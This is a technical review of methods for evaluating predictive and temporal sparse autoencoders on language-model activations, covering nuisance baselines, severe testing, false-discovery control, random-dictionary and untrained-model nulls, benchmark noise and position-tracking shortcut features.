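The target is an activation later in the same text, and R² is the share of its variance that a regression explains. The nuisances are position, current token and document identity. Researchers fit both regressions on one set of documents and measure R² on another. They have to split the data by document because tokens from the same text share so much context that a regression fitted on some of them would predict the others better than it predicts tokens from a new text.

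The following invented values show why the subtraction matters.

| Predictors | R², ordinary SAE | R², predictive SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Code alone | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Nuisances alone | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Nuisances and code | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Incremental prediction | 0.06 | 0.07 |

The predictive SAE leads by 0.10 when judged by the code alone but by 0.01 in incremental prediction, so the nuisances already supplied most of the information behind the apparent gain. None of the main gains claimed for the four methods described above is measured as incremental prediction. The information in the code and the nuisances could overlap substantially, at least for position. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), regressions on full activations explained more than 90% of the variance of log position in held-out text in each of eight models.

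Document identity is hard to include because a regression can learn a separate constant for each training document, but those constants are useless for a new document. One solution is to describe each document by its average activation over the first 100 tokens and score only later tokens. This test is strict because the description also captures the topic, so a feature that only detects that a text is about plants adds nothing to the prediction. Researchers who think topic should count can use a coarser description, such as the website the text came from, as long as they choose before seeing which version gives the larger gain.

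The regression should also model the nuisances flexibly. If the relationship between the target and position is curved but the regression fits only a straight line, the code gets credit for the curvature that the line misses. A code with 16,000 entries can also easily fit noise, so adding it may lower R² on new documents. Both SAEs therefore need the same procedure for limiting overfitting, tuned on a third set of documents.

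### Information about later tokens

A drawback of predicting activations is that much of their variance may have little to do with the later text. An experiment in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) shows how to use the later tokens as the target instead.

They trained a matrix W that converts Gemma-2-2B's activation at one token into a vector from which the model's own output layer predicts a later token, up to five positions ahead. They kept the output layer frozen, so W had to extract the information about the later token from the current activation. They then decomposed W to find the input directions that most affect its output, and computed the cosine between the space these directions span and the encoder direction of each feature in a public SAE. A cosine of 1 means that the feature lies entirely within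 that space, and a cosine of 0 means that W does not use it.

They compared this with a measurement of when a feature affects the model's output. They removed each feature at the token where it was most active and recorded how far the model's predictions changed:

Q = (total change in predictions for later tokens) / (change in the prediction for the next token)

A high Q means that most of a feature's effect comes later. The correlation between Q and how much W relies on a feature was negative at every distance, so the features most useful for predicting later tokens tended to be those that act on the very next one. If models stored information specifically for later use, we would expect W to rely on features with a high Q. Rofin and colleagues take this result as strong evidence that a model's ability to look ahead comes from neighbouring predictions needing similar features, and not from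 planning. Even a large incremental prediction from a predictive SAE would therefore not show that the language model uses the features to prepare what comes later.

The experiment has no nuisance baseline, which a test of a dictionary needs because W can also use the identity of the current token. The cosine also ignores how often and how strongly a feature fires. Researchers can fix both problems by training one map from the nuisances and another from the nuisances plus the code, passing the outputs of both maps through the frozen output layer, and comparing the prediction losses on new documents.

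The same study gives a reason not to dismiss position as noise. Rofin and colleagues traced which part of the training signal produced each feature in small models trained on children's stories. Features for parts of speech and grammatical relations developed mainly because they help predict the next token. For position in the story, the signal from later tokens was stronger than the signal from the next token in the middle layers. Position is a nuisance only in the sense that it can be known without an SAE.

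### Tests that a false claim would fail

Passing a test is weak evidence for a claim if a false claim would have passed too. Karl Popper argued that science advances by exposing claims to tests that could refute them. Taken strictly, his standard requires observations that the claim rules out completely, and *Possibility-theoretic statistical inference offers performance and probativeness assurances* (2023) points out that limited data cannot meet this standard. Deborah Mayo's account of severe testing uses probabilities instead. As *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) summarizes it, a claim gains credibility by passing a test that would probably have found a flaw if one existed. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) applies this to claims about mechanisms inside networks. Researchers should ask how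 likely their method is to reveal that a mechanism is absent, and they can find out by trying the method on systems whose design they know.

Showing that features persist is not a severe test of whether they follow meaning, since features that track position persist too.

Li, Ren and Shakhnarovich (2026), in *Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test*, built a much more severe test for a similar problem. A feature that seems to encode motion may only encode where an object is, because moving objects change position. They made videos of a white ball on a grey background and started the ball at random points in an area larger than the screen. The area was large enough that, averaged over starting points, the ball was equally likely to be anywhere on the screen in every frame. A feature that depends only on position then has the same expected activation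 μ in every frame. Its expected covariance with, say, speed is

μ × average over frames of (speed − mean speed) = 0

because deviations from a mean add up to zero. A covariance clearly different from zero therefore rules out a feature that tracks position alone.

They also checked the test on cases where they knew the answer. It flagged none of the 6,144 SAE features from an image model that can't combine frames, compared with 0.2% to 2.8% of features from the video models. In artificial data, it flagged 0 of 200 directions without motion content, and 20 of 20 once motion made up 0.0063% of a direction's squared length. Real activations may be less clear-cut, but a test with both checks is informative whether a feature passes or fails.

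Even so, the test supports only the claim it was designed to check. Erasing the flagged features from one video model, V-JEPA2, lowered its accuracy at classifying actions from 0.681 to 0.578. Erasing features with little relation to motion lowered it more, to 0.540. The model encodes motion, but the experiment gives no evidence that it relies on the flagged features more than on others.

### When the fault lies in the test

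A failed test doesn't always refute the claim. The French physicist Pierre Duhem observed in the early twentieth century that no experiment tests a hypothesis alone. A prediction follows from the hypothesis together with assumptions about the instruments and the conditions, so a failed prediction shows only that at least one of these is wrong. A predictive SAE could score badly because its code contains nothing new, but also because the probe was too weak, training stopped too early, or the researchers copied settings that suited the baseline.

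*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) tested whether sparse autoencoder (SAE) features that matched known features also had a causal effect. In a degraded SAE, up to 77% of the matched features had none, compared with 9% in an excellent one. Someone who tested only the degraded SAE might have blamed SAEs in general rather than the quality of that one.

Researchers can't remove the auxiliary assumptions, but they can test them separately and set the pass marks beforehand. In Li's study of vision encoders, one control used a copy of each SAE with its features reordered and rescaled so that their contributions stayed the same. Every pair had to pass. In another copy, he assigned the encoder's weights to the wrong features but left the dictionary directions unchanged. Those pairs were supposed to fail, and all did.

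A predictive SAE needs similar checks. When researchers add a signal of known size to the later activations, the regression should recover it. Both SAEs should reach a stated FVE. A regression on the full activation should also beat the nuisances, since otherwise there may be no predictive information for any code to add. If these checks succeed and the main test fails, researchers can no longer reasonably blame the probe or the training. If a check fails, the main result is not evidence for or against the claim.

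Vague predictions make it easier to blame a failure on something other than the claim. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) derives from a mathematical theory that many features of a small SAE should reappear in all larger ones, contrary to the common view that features split as dictionaries grow. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 entries had matches in all five larger sizes. This is a surprising success, but it is unclear what would have counted as failure. Peng and colleagues predicted "many" matches without giving a number, and their theory holds only if the sparsity is chosen appropriately. If the share had been 20%, they could have called that many, or concluded that the sparsity was wrong.

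### Narrowing a claim and rescuing it

Researchers whose claim fails a test may reasonably narrow it, provided they report the failure and test the narrower claim on data that had no part in choosing it. A change that only stops the failed result from counting is an ad hoc rescue. For example, if a predictive SAE shows no gain on new documents, the team could claim that the gain is limited to fiction and test this on fiction it has not yet examined. Claiming instead that the gain is limited to "truly temporal" features would be an ad hoc rescue if the team identified those features by their gain.

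Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, provide a real case that is harder to judge. They studied when a dictionary uses one shared feature for a family of concepts, such as fruit, instead of separate features for apple, banana and pear. Their theory favors sharing when the penalty on each active feature exceeds a threshold, so families with a higher threshold should share less. Before the experiment, they committed to a prediction that the rank correlation between the estimated threshold and the measured sharing would be −0.6 or lower across 50 word families in Pythia-160M. The measured correlation was +0.41.

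They traced the wrong sign to family size, K. They had measured sharing as the fraction of a family's words with the same strongest feature. Even if every word has its own feature, this fraction is 1/K, or 0.25 for a family of four and 0.10 for a family of ten. The estimated threshold contains the factor K/(K − 1), which also falls as families grow, from 1.33 to 1.11 for the same sizes. Both numbers are therefore higher for small families, whether or not the theory is true. But controlling for family size only reduced the correlation to +0.14, which still doesn't support the prediction.

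Zhang and colleagues then developed a different statistic, based on the directions of the dictionary entries, and fixed it before testing it on word families they had not used. The correlations were −0.605 at layer 6 and −0.914 at layer 11, far outside the range for randomly assembled families. This was mostly a proper way to narrow the claim, because the new statistic could have failed on the new families and the appendix reports the original failure in full. But the surviving claim is much smaller. It concerns how the dictionary is arranged, not which features fire, and it uses a different statistic at each of two layers of one model. The abstract reports the success but omits the failed prediction, which readers need to see how much the claim has shrunk.

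### Searching thousands of features

Even with a fixed hypothesis, testing thousands of features can produce many false alarms. If none of a dictionary's 16,384 features is related to later text, a test with a 5% false alarm rate will still flag about 819 of them. An example chosen from those 819 may look convincing.

The simplest protection is to select features on one set of documents and test them on another. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which here gives about 0.000003. This guards against even a single false alarm but misses many weak effects. A more lenient method limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false discoveries among the selected features. *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (Burns, Thomason and Tansey, 2019) applied this approach to interpreting machine-learning models.

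Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applies it to SAEs using a method called Model-X knockoffs. For every feature, the method generates an artificial partner, the knockoff. The knockoffs have the same correlations with one another and with the other features as the originals do, but they add no information about the label once the originals are known. A regression then predicts the label from all features and all knockoffs together. Each feature gets the score

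W = |weight of the feature| − |weight of its knockoff|

A feature that adds nothing is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of scores below −t is therefore an estimate of how many useless features score above t. For a target rate q, the method selects all features with W ≥ t, using the smallest t for which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q

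Enkhbayar took 512 features from an SAE on layer 3 of Pythia-70M and asked which help to tell positive from negative film reviews. With q = 0.1, the method selected 129. The formula implies that at most 11 features had equally strong negative scores, because (1 + 11)/129 is 0.093 and a twelfth would raise the ratio above 0.1.

The guarantee depends on knowing how the features are distributed. Enkhbayar approximated them with a Gaussian distribution, although SAE activations are never negative and are often exactly zero. He also kept only the most active 512 of 32,768 features and used one layer and one seed. A feature can go unselected because its effect is weak or because another feature carries the same information, so his conclusion that the other 75% carry no relevant signal doesn't follow. He also interprets strongly negative scores as a sign of misleading features, but useless features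 produce negative scores by chance, and the method relies on this.

For predictive features, the label would be some property of the later text, and the regression would include the nuisance variables so that a feature is selected only if it adds predictive information beyond them. The method also assumes independent examples. Tokens from one document are not independent, so a careful test would use one token per document.

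### What each failure refutes

Researchers can draw up the table below before training anything, replacing "the minimum" with their own minimum gain. The shortcut row covers the nuisance variables in the regression and also stock phrases, because the falsification study of reasoning features, discussed later, tests for stock phrases. How many seeds to average over is a separate statistical question.

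| Criterion | Result that counts as failure | What the failure refutes | Narrower claim that may survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | The gain falls below the minimum once the comparison accounts for position, current token, document identity and fixed wording | The code contains more information about later text than obvious cues do | The code makes those cues easier to read off |
| Reconstruction | The gain falls below the minimum at equal L0 and FVE | The predictive objective improves the dictionary at no cost | The objective trades a stated loss of FVE for a stated gain in prediction |
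| Seed | The average gain over seeds is below the minimum | The objective reliably produces the gain | One particular trained dictionary scores well on new data |
| Layer | The gain reaches the minimum only at some of the layers named in advance | The method works throughout the model | The method works at those layers, if fresh training runs confirm it |
| Model | The gain is missing in a second model family | The method works for language models in general | The method works for the first model |

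The failures listed in these rows are not equally serious. A gain limited to one layer or one model is still a gain in prediction, and may be all that a user of that model needs. Failing the shortcut test is more serious, because the features are then predictive only in the sense that a page number predicts how soon a book will end.

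## Scores that improve by construction, and baselines that have learned nothing

A refutation criterion is useless if the score it uses was almost bound to improve. The training loss may reward that score directly, or the score may be so easy to reach that a dictionary with random parts does nearly as well.

### Smoothness

The Temporal SAE's loss rewards high-level codes that stay similar from one token to the next, and Bhalla and colleagues report that its features are smoother. For each feature that fires at least once in a text, they find the largest change between neighbouring tokens, relative to how far the activation itself moved:

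maximum over t of |fᵢ(xₜ) − fᵢ(xₜ₋₁)| / ‖xₜ − xₜ₋₁‖

They average this over features and then over texts. Lower scores are smoother.

| Model | SAE | All features | High-level | Low-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Temporal | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Pythia-160M | Matryoshka | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 0.13 | – | – |
| Gemma-2-2B | Temporal | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
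| Gemma-2-2B | Matryoshka | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 0.13 | – | – |

The high-level features are clearly smoother than the Matryoshka SAE's, but they were trained to be smooth. Their smoothness confirms that the loss worked and provides little evidence about whether the features are more meaningful. The smoothness of the dictionary as a whole hardly changed, because the low-level features became rougher.

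The score is also a poor measure of persistence. Suppose the activation moves by a distance of 20 at every token. A feature that switches from 0 to 4 once and stays on for a hundred tokens scores 4/20, or 0.2, and so does a feature that flickers between 0 and 4 at every token, because only the largest jump counts. The score also depends on scale. Halving a feature's activations and doubling the length of its dictionary vector leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves the score.

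Even a score that the loss favours can move in the wrong direction. When *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* retrained the Temporal SAE, the scores on Gemma came out the same, but on Pythia the high-level features were rougher than the low-level ones (0.18 against 0.11). The retrained version weighted the reconstruction terms differently, which may be the reason. It may also be that the contrastive loss uses cosine similarity, which ignores the size of the codes, while the smoothness score depends on it. Bhalla and colleagues also found, surprisingly, that replacing the contrastive loss with a plain penalty on the squared change between tokens made the high-level score worse by 0.07.

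For the Persistent SAE, the link between method and score is a matter of arithmetic. The decoder reads a running average h of the token-wise activations a, and the definition of h implies

h(t) − h(t−1) = (1 − λ) · (a(t) − h(t−1))

With λ = 0.99, a feature whose token-wise activation (a) jumps between 0 and 10 at every token has a state (h) that never moves by more than 0.1 per token, so a very unsteady detector can have a smooth state. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* measures smoothness on h and reports 0.05 on Pythia and 0.03 on Gemma for the slow features, compared with 0.15 and 0.14 for BatchTopK SAEs, which have no running average. But its automatic explanation scores describe a, so the two measurements together don't show that a slow feature is both steady and easy to explain.

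### Smoothing an ordinary dictionary

Researchers who want smooth codes can train an ordinary SAE and then average its codes over time. A predictive objective should beat this simple baseline on a score other than smoothness.

In *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Dokme and Vishwanath (2026) made this comparison for video. They applied DINOv2, a model trained on still images, to each frame of 10,000 short clips of people handling objects, and trained SAEs on its activations. One version had a contrastive loss that paired the same image position in consecutive frames. They measured coherence as the correlation between a feature's value in one frame and its value in the next. They then used a probe to identify which of 174 actions each clip showed.

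The rival methods used the ordinary SAE's codes z. Two of them computed a running average,

z̃ₜ = α·zₜ + (1 − α)·z̃ₜ₋₁

and the third chose each frame's active features from those active in that frame or the one before.

| Code | Coherence | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 0.277 | 19.1% |
| Running average, α = 0.3 | 0.280 | 7.1% |
| Running average, α = 0.5 | 0.210 | 7.8% |
| Features from two frames | 0.150 | 8.2% |
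| Contrastive SAE | 0.299 | 20.2% |

Dokme and Vishwanath conclude that temporal training does more than smooth the codes, because smoothing cut the probe's accuracy by more than half. They also write that smoothing raises coherence by construction, yet two of the three smoothed codes were less coherent than the original. This is hard to explain, because in a long sequence a running average with α = 0.5 should have a correlation of at least 0.5 between neighbouring frames, even if the original values were unrelated. Clips of 16 frames lower such estimates, but they lower the estimate for the ordinary SAE too. Until someone explains these figures, the contrastive SAE's advantage over smoothing is weak evidence. Its lead over the ordinary SAE is more believable, but it is only 1.1 percentage points.

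For language models, *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* compares its method with a baseline that adds running averages to an already trained SAE, using fixed or learned values of λ. It attributes its method's advantage to learning the features and their timescales together. Averaging the codes of a trained SAE is the right baseline, especially for the claim about prompt injection, where a comparison with the unaveraged codes of other SAEs mixes the effect of memory with the effect of training. A careful test would choose the amount of smoothing on separate documents, to make the baseline as strong as possible.

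### Averaging or predicting

A predictive method often changes several things at once. If we arrange the dictionaries that Wang and colleagues compared by input and training target, we see which comparisons can isolate the effect of prediction.

| | Encodes single tokens | Encodes the average of a chunk |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructs its own input | BatchTopK | Mean-Chunk |
| Also agrees with or predicts a neighbour | Temporal SAE | Joint-Chunk |
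| Only predicts a neighbour | – | Cross-Chunk |

Mean-Chunk had twice BatchTopK's share of high-level features, although it predicts nothing. Cross-Chunk or Joint-Chunk would have to beat Mean-Chunk, not just BatchTopK, before a gain on this measure could be credited to prediction.

Cross-Chunk's lead at finding the other half of a document resembles the smoothness result, because its loss trains it on nearly the same task. The score might not have risen if training had failed, but a rise was expected and doesn't show that individual features became more meaningful.

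A researcher who wants to attribute a result to chunk-level training should also test a token-level SAE whose feature activations are averaged afterwards, because averaging during training and averaging afterwards can favour different features. Suppose the encoder's output for one feature, before ReLU removes negative values, is 3 on one token and −3 on the next. A token-level SAE gives feature activations of 3 and 0, which average to 1.5. An SAE that encodes the average of the two tokens' model activations gets (3 − 3)/2 = 0, so the feature is inactive.

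The Temporal SAE can be compared more cleanly with the Matryoshka SAE, which has a similar nested loss but no contrastive term. Bhalla and colleagues also tried replacing the contrastive loss with the plain penalty on change. The accuracy of five-feature probes on Pythia then fell by 0.07 for identifying a question's subject and by 0.10 for identifying the question itself. Pushing neighbouring codes together is therefore not enough to produce the reported gain, and the decoys in the contrastive loss matter.

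### Dictionaries with random parts

The comparisons so far involve trained dictionaries. A null baseline shows how much of a score remains when nothing relevant has been learned. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built three baselines by restricting one part of an SAE and training the rest as usual:

- The frozen decoder has random dictionary directions that never change. Training can only affect when each feature fires and how strongly.
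- The frozen encoder has random encoder weights. Training can set the firing thresholds and the dictionary directions.
- The soft-frozen decoder starts from random directions and can adjust them, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

They trained these on layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, with dictionaries of 73,728 and 131,072 features. The table gives their averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma, with about 160 active features per token. They drew the directions for one frozen decoder uniformly, and those for the other from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations. Guessing would give a probe accuracy of 0.50.

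| Dictionary | FVE | Probe, one feature | Probe, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder, uniform | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.562 |
| Frozen decoder, real covariance | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder, uniform | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |

The causal editing test, RAVEL, changes features so that the model gives a different answer about one attribute of an entity. For instance, the model should say that Paris is in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score is the average of how often the intended attribute changes and how often the others stay the same.

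Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). Each baseline figure is the best score from any baseline on that measure, and no single baseline achieved all three. The frozen decoder scored best on probing, and the soft-frozen decoder scored best on editing.

Describing the soft-frozen decoder as nearly random is also misleading. A unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its random starting direction r can be written as

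d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is any unit vector perpendicular to r. Training can choose u freely. If the direction it needs is perpendicular to r, as almost any direction nearly is in a space this large, d can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The baseline can therefore learn a great deal. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random entry has practically no chance of starting within 0.8 of a given feature. That is correct, but a dictionary entry can be useful without coming that close.

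The fully frozen directions are a stricter null, and the result against them depends on the measure. For JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a firing threshold for each feature, the uniform frozen decoder reached 0.702 with one-feature probes, and the trained SAE reached 0.704. This is strong evidence that such probes don't require learned directions. The researchers suggest that among tens of thousands of features, some will fit a concept by chance. The gap was wider with five-feature probes, where the frozen decoder reached 0.771 and the trained SAE 0.843.

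In the causal editing test, an edit that changes nothing would score 0.5 overall, from 0 for the intended attribute and 1 for the others. On layer 12, frozen decoders scored about 0.56, not far above that baseline, while the trained SAE scored 0.72, so the gap is larger than it looks from the raw scores. On layer 19, all BatchTopK versions, including the trained one, scored between 0.49 and 0.51. None of them did the task, so their similar scores can't show how random dictionaries compare with trained ones.

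Trained SAEs also did better in the significance tests than the word "match" implies. Across all settings, they were significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on FVE, 21 of 30 on one-feature probes and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three seeds, a non-significant difference doesn't show that two methods are equal.

The null comparison undermines automatic explanation scores most. In a single training run, the soft-frozen BatchTopK SAE scored 0.88 and the trained one 0.90. Even with a frozen encoder, whose features respond to random directions in activation space, about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. Some had descriptions as abstract as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". A selection of well-described features is therefore poor evidence that a new training method found something.

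One possible reply is that SAE features may be meaningful in groups, even if single entries aren't. Korznikov and colleagues answer that the best baselines were only 3% to 8% worse with five-feature probes, and that researchers label and steer single features anyway. Another reply comes from their own experiment with artificial activations. When all the true directions were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, so the failure of other designs isn't inevitable. When some directions were much rarer than others, it recovered 43%, and the other three designs recovered 7% to 9%. On real activations, however, frozen TopK dictionaries also stayed close to the trained one. The researchers present this as a criticism of current evaluations, not a verdict against SAEs.

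Dokme and Vishwanath found a similar pattern in video and drew a more favourable conclusion. Their SAE with a frozen random decoder reached 19.6% probe accuracy, compared with 19.7% for the one with a trained decoder, but its FVE was only 0.578, compared with 0.910. They take the gap in reconstruction as proof that the decoder learned real structure. The gap does show that the decoder learned to fit the data, but the nearly equal probe scores show that this fit wasn't needed to recognize the actions.

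For a predictive SAE, the most useful version of this null keeps the new objective and freezes the decoder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the objective raises probe accuracy from 0.70 to 0.75 in a trained dictionary and from 0.66 to 0.71 in a frozen one. The trained dictionary scores higher with or without the objective, but the objective adds 0.05 to both, so that gain doesn't depend on learning better directions. The encoder may only have learned to activate features at more useful times. That could still help a user, but it wouldn't support the claim that the method discovers more meaningful directions.

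### SAEs on untrained language models

Freezing parts of an SAE tests whether dictionary learning matters. Another baseline trains the SAE as usual but removes what the language model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared the trained models with three random versions. The first used the weights from before training. The second replaced all weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance as the trained ones. The third did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input and output.

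They also included a control that should fail. It used the trained language model but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred.

Llama-3.1-70B described 100 features sampled from each SAE, and was then tested on whether it could use a description to tell correctly marked tokens from incorrectly marked ones. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random models overlapped across layers, while the control stayed near chance. Reconstruction measures were also often similar. The gap between trained and random models was wider for small models such as Pythia-70M, which agrees with Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that explanation scores distinguished trained from random one-layer models.

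The control helps explain the result. A random network still turns the same token into similar activations each time, so an SAE can find features that fire on one particular word. Such features are very easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of a feature's activation over different tokens:

H = −Σᵥ pᵥ log₂ pᵥ

where pᵥ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token v in its most strongly activating texts. A feature that fires only on "bank" has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers. In random models, it tended to stay lower, so their features remained tied to single tokens. But the control had high entropy throughout, since its features fired on nothing consistent. High entropy is a sign of abstraction only if the feature can also be explained.

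One fair objection is that random networks do compute something. They may preserve the sparse structure of language, or even add to it, and an SAE that finds this structure isn't making an error. Heap and colleagues accept this possibility. The null shows only that an explanation score can't be used to tell whether the structure comes from training. Karvonen and co-workers found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suspect that language differs because its meaningful concepts are already sparse in the input, while a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be.

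An untrained transformer would be an especially informative baseline for predictive SAEs because it still mixes information from earlier tokens. If its attention is spread almost evenly, as it often is before training, each layer adds something close to an average over the text so far. After 200 tokens, one more token changes that average by only about one part in 200. Training an SAE with a predictive objective could therefore produce slowly changing features that identify a text's vocabulary, even though the network has learned nothing about language. If a Temporal or Persistent SAE separated subjects as well in this network as in a trained one, the separation would not be evidence about what the trained model represents.

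### How much benchmark scores move on their own

A gain also has to exceed the noise of the measurement. Chanin took one published SAE for Gemma-2-2B and ran each test in SAEBench, a widely used collection of SAE evaluations, five times with different random seeds. The SAE was the same each time, so any difference came from the evaluation. If single scores have a standard deviation of s, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of s√2. With s estimated from only five runs, the smallest difference that counts as reliable at the 95% level is

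2.78 × s√2 ≈ 3.93s

| Evaluation | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| One-feature probe, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| One-feature probe, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Automatic explanation | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Causal editing (RAVEL) | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 features | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |

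The probe with 113 datasets is nearly nine times as precise as the one with five. A gain of 0.02 would be well above the noise with 113 datasets but well within it with five. These thresholds come from one SAE and don't account for variation between training runs, so they are closer to a minimum than a safe margin.

The last two evaluations in the table failed more basic tests than precision, of whether they measure the right thing. Spurious correlation removal trains a probe on biased data, such as texts in which all the doctors are men, and checks whether removing the gender features corrects the probe. Targeted probe perturbation removes the features that matter most for one class and checks that the probes for other classes are unharmed. Chanin tracked both scores as SAEs trained. With 500 features removed, both scores fell over the course of training, which would imply that the dictionaries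 were better before they had learned anything.

He also tried the evaluations on artificial activations with known features. Spurious correlation removal ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs, even at its standard setting of 10 features. At 500 features, its rank correlation with true dictionary quality was −0.64. For targeted probe perturbation at its standard setting, the correlation was −0.03. Probes did much better, with correlations of up to 0.87, but their accuracy saturates. With 16 features, nearly every SAE exceeded 99% accuracy on single true features, although the SAEs' match to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A predictive SAE could therefore improve substantially without changing such a score.

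### How much explanation scores move

Automatic explanations involve more choices than most benchmarks do, including which texts to use, which examples to show, which model writes the description and how it is worded. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied these four choices for about 250 features from SAEs on Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, using four scoring methods. Two of these were simulation, in which a language model predicts a feature's activation on each token, and detection, in which it only decides whether a text activates the feature.

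To measure consistency, they used the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance within features is how much a feature's score changes when the procedure changes. An ICC near 1 means some features reliably score higher than others, and an ICC near 0 means the differences between features are mostly noise. When only the random draw of example texts changed, the ICC on Pythia was −0.02 for simulation and 0.18 for detection. When only the wording of the description changed, it was 0.86 and 0.82. The scores are therefore sensitive to what a description says but depend heavily on which examples the evaluator draws.

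They then compared these effects with the effect of the SAE design, using BatchTopK, Matryoshka and standard SAEs. For simulation on Pythia, the draw accounted for 59% of the variance in scores and the design for less than 7%. The design's share was largest for detection on Apertus, at 11%, but the choice of text collection accounted for 50% there. van der Ben and colleagues conclude that researchers can't reliably attribute a difference in scores to the design if they compare designs on one text collection with one draw.

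That conclusion is too strong for averages over many features. If the noise is independent from feature to feature, averaging over 250 features makes it about 16 times smaller. Chanin found that reseeding had a small effect on average explanation scores, which is consistent with this. And when two SAEs go through the same procedure, a choice that raises both scores equally doesn't change the difference between them. A careful comparison within one study can therefore detect a modest difference, even though each feature's score is unreliable.

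Comparisons between studies have no such protection. For a BatchTopK SAE on layer 8 of Pythia-160M with a limit of 20 active features, Bhalla and colleagues report an explanation score of 0.85, while *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* reports 0.91. For the Temporal SAE, the scores are 0.81 and 0.87. The studies trained their own dictionaries and used different scoring procedures. Both scores are 0.06 higher in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, which is more than the 0.04 difference between the two methods within each study.

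Picking out individual features is even riskier. Van der Ben and colleagues selected the ten features with the best simulation scores on the Pile, then did the same on C4, another general collection of web text. The two lists overlapped no more than random lists would. Two random sets of ten out of 250 share only 0.4 features on average, so the exact figure means little, but a stable ranking would have produced far more overlap. The ten best-explained predictive features in a paper may therefore have ranked highest by chance, unless they also score well on examples that were not used to choose them.

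## Shortcuts through position and document identity

Neighbouring tokens share nearly all their context, which identifies the document, and their activations also carry information about their positions, which differ by one. A code that keeps only document identity and position can therefore match neighbouring tokens and satisfy a predictive objective very well without representing what the text is about. Its features would be shortcut features, which score well by tracking an easy correlate instead of the content they are claimed to represent.

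### Position features and where they occur

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, looked for position tracking in public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. They tested only dense features, which are active on more than 10% of tokens and which some researchers had suspected of being training artefacts. They projected activations from 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens each onto each feature's dictionary direction. They then computed the rank correlation between this projection and the token's distance from the start of the text, the last line break and the last full stop. They counted a feature as tracking position in the text, paragraph or sentence if the corresponding correlation was above 0.4 or below −0.4.

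Features for position in the sentence or paragraph occur mostly before layer 10, while features for position in the whole text occur throughout the model. Any of these positions helps to match neighbouring tokens, because it changes by only one between them unless a boundary intervenes. The Temporal SAE for Gemma uses layer 12, where position in the whole text is probably the main one available, though Pythia-160M may differ.

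The search will have missed some position features. A rank correlation detects steady rises and falls, so a feature that fires only near the middle of a text would score about zero. The search also excluded features active on fewer than 10% of tokens.

These features seem to reflect a signal in the language model rather than a mistake by the SAE. Sun and colleagues removed the space spanned by the dense features from the activations of layer 25, then trained a new SAE on what was left. It learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the space spanned by an equal number of ordinary features, the new SAE learned dense features again. The test covered dense features as a group, not position features in particular. Tracking position can help a model predict, for example, when a sentence will end. A position feature becomes a shortcut only when researchers present its persistence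 as evidence of meaning.

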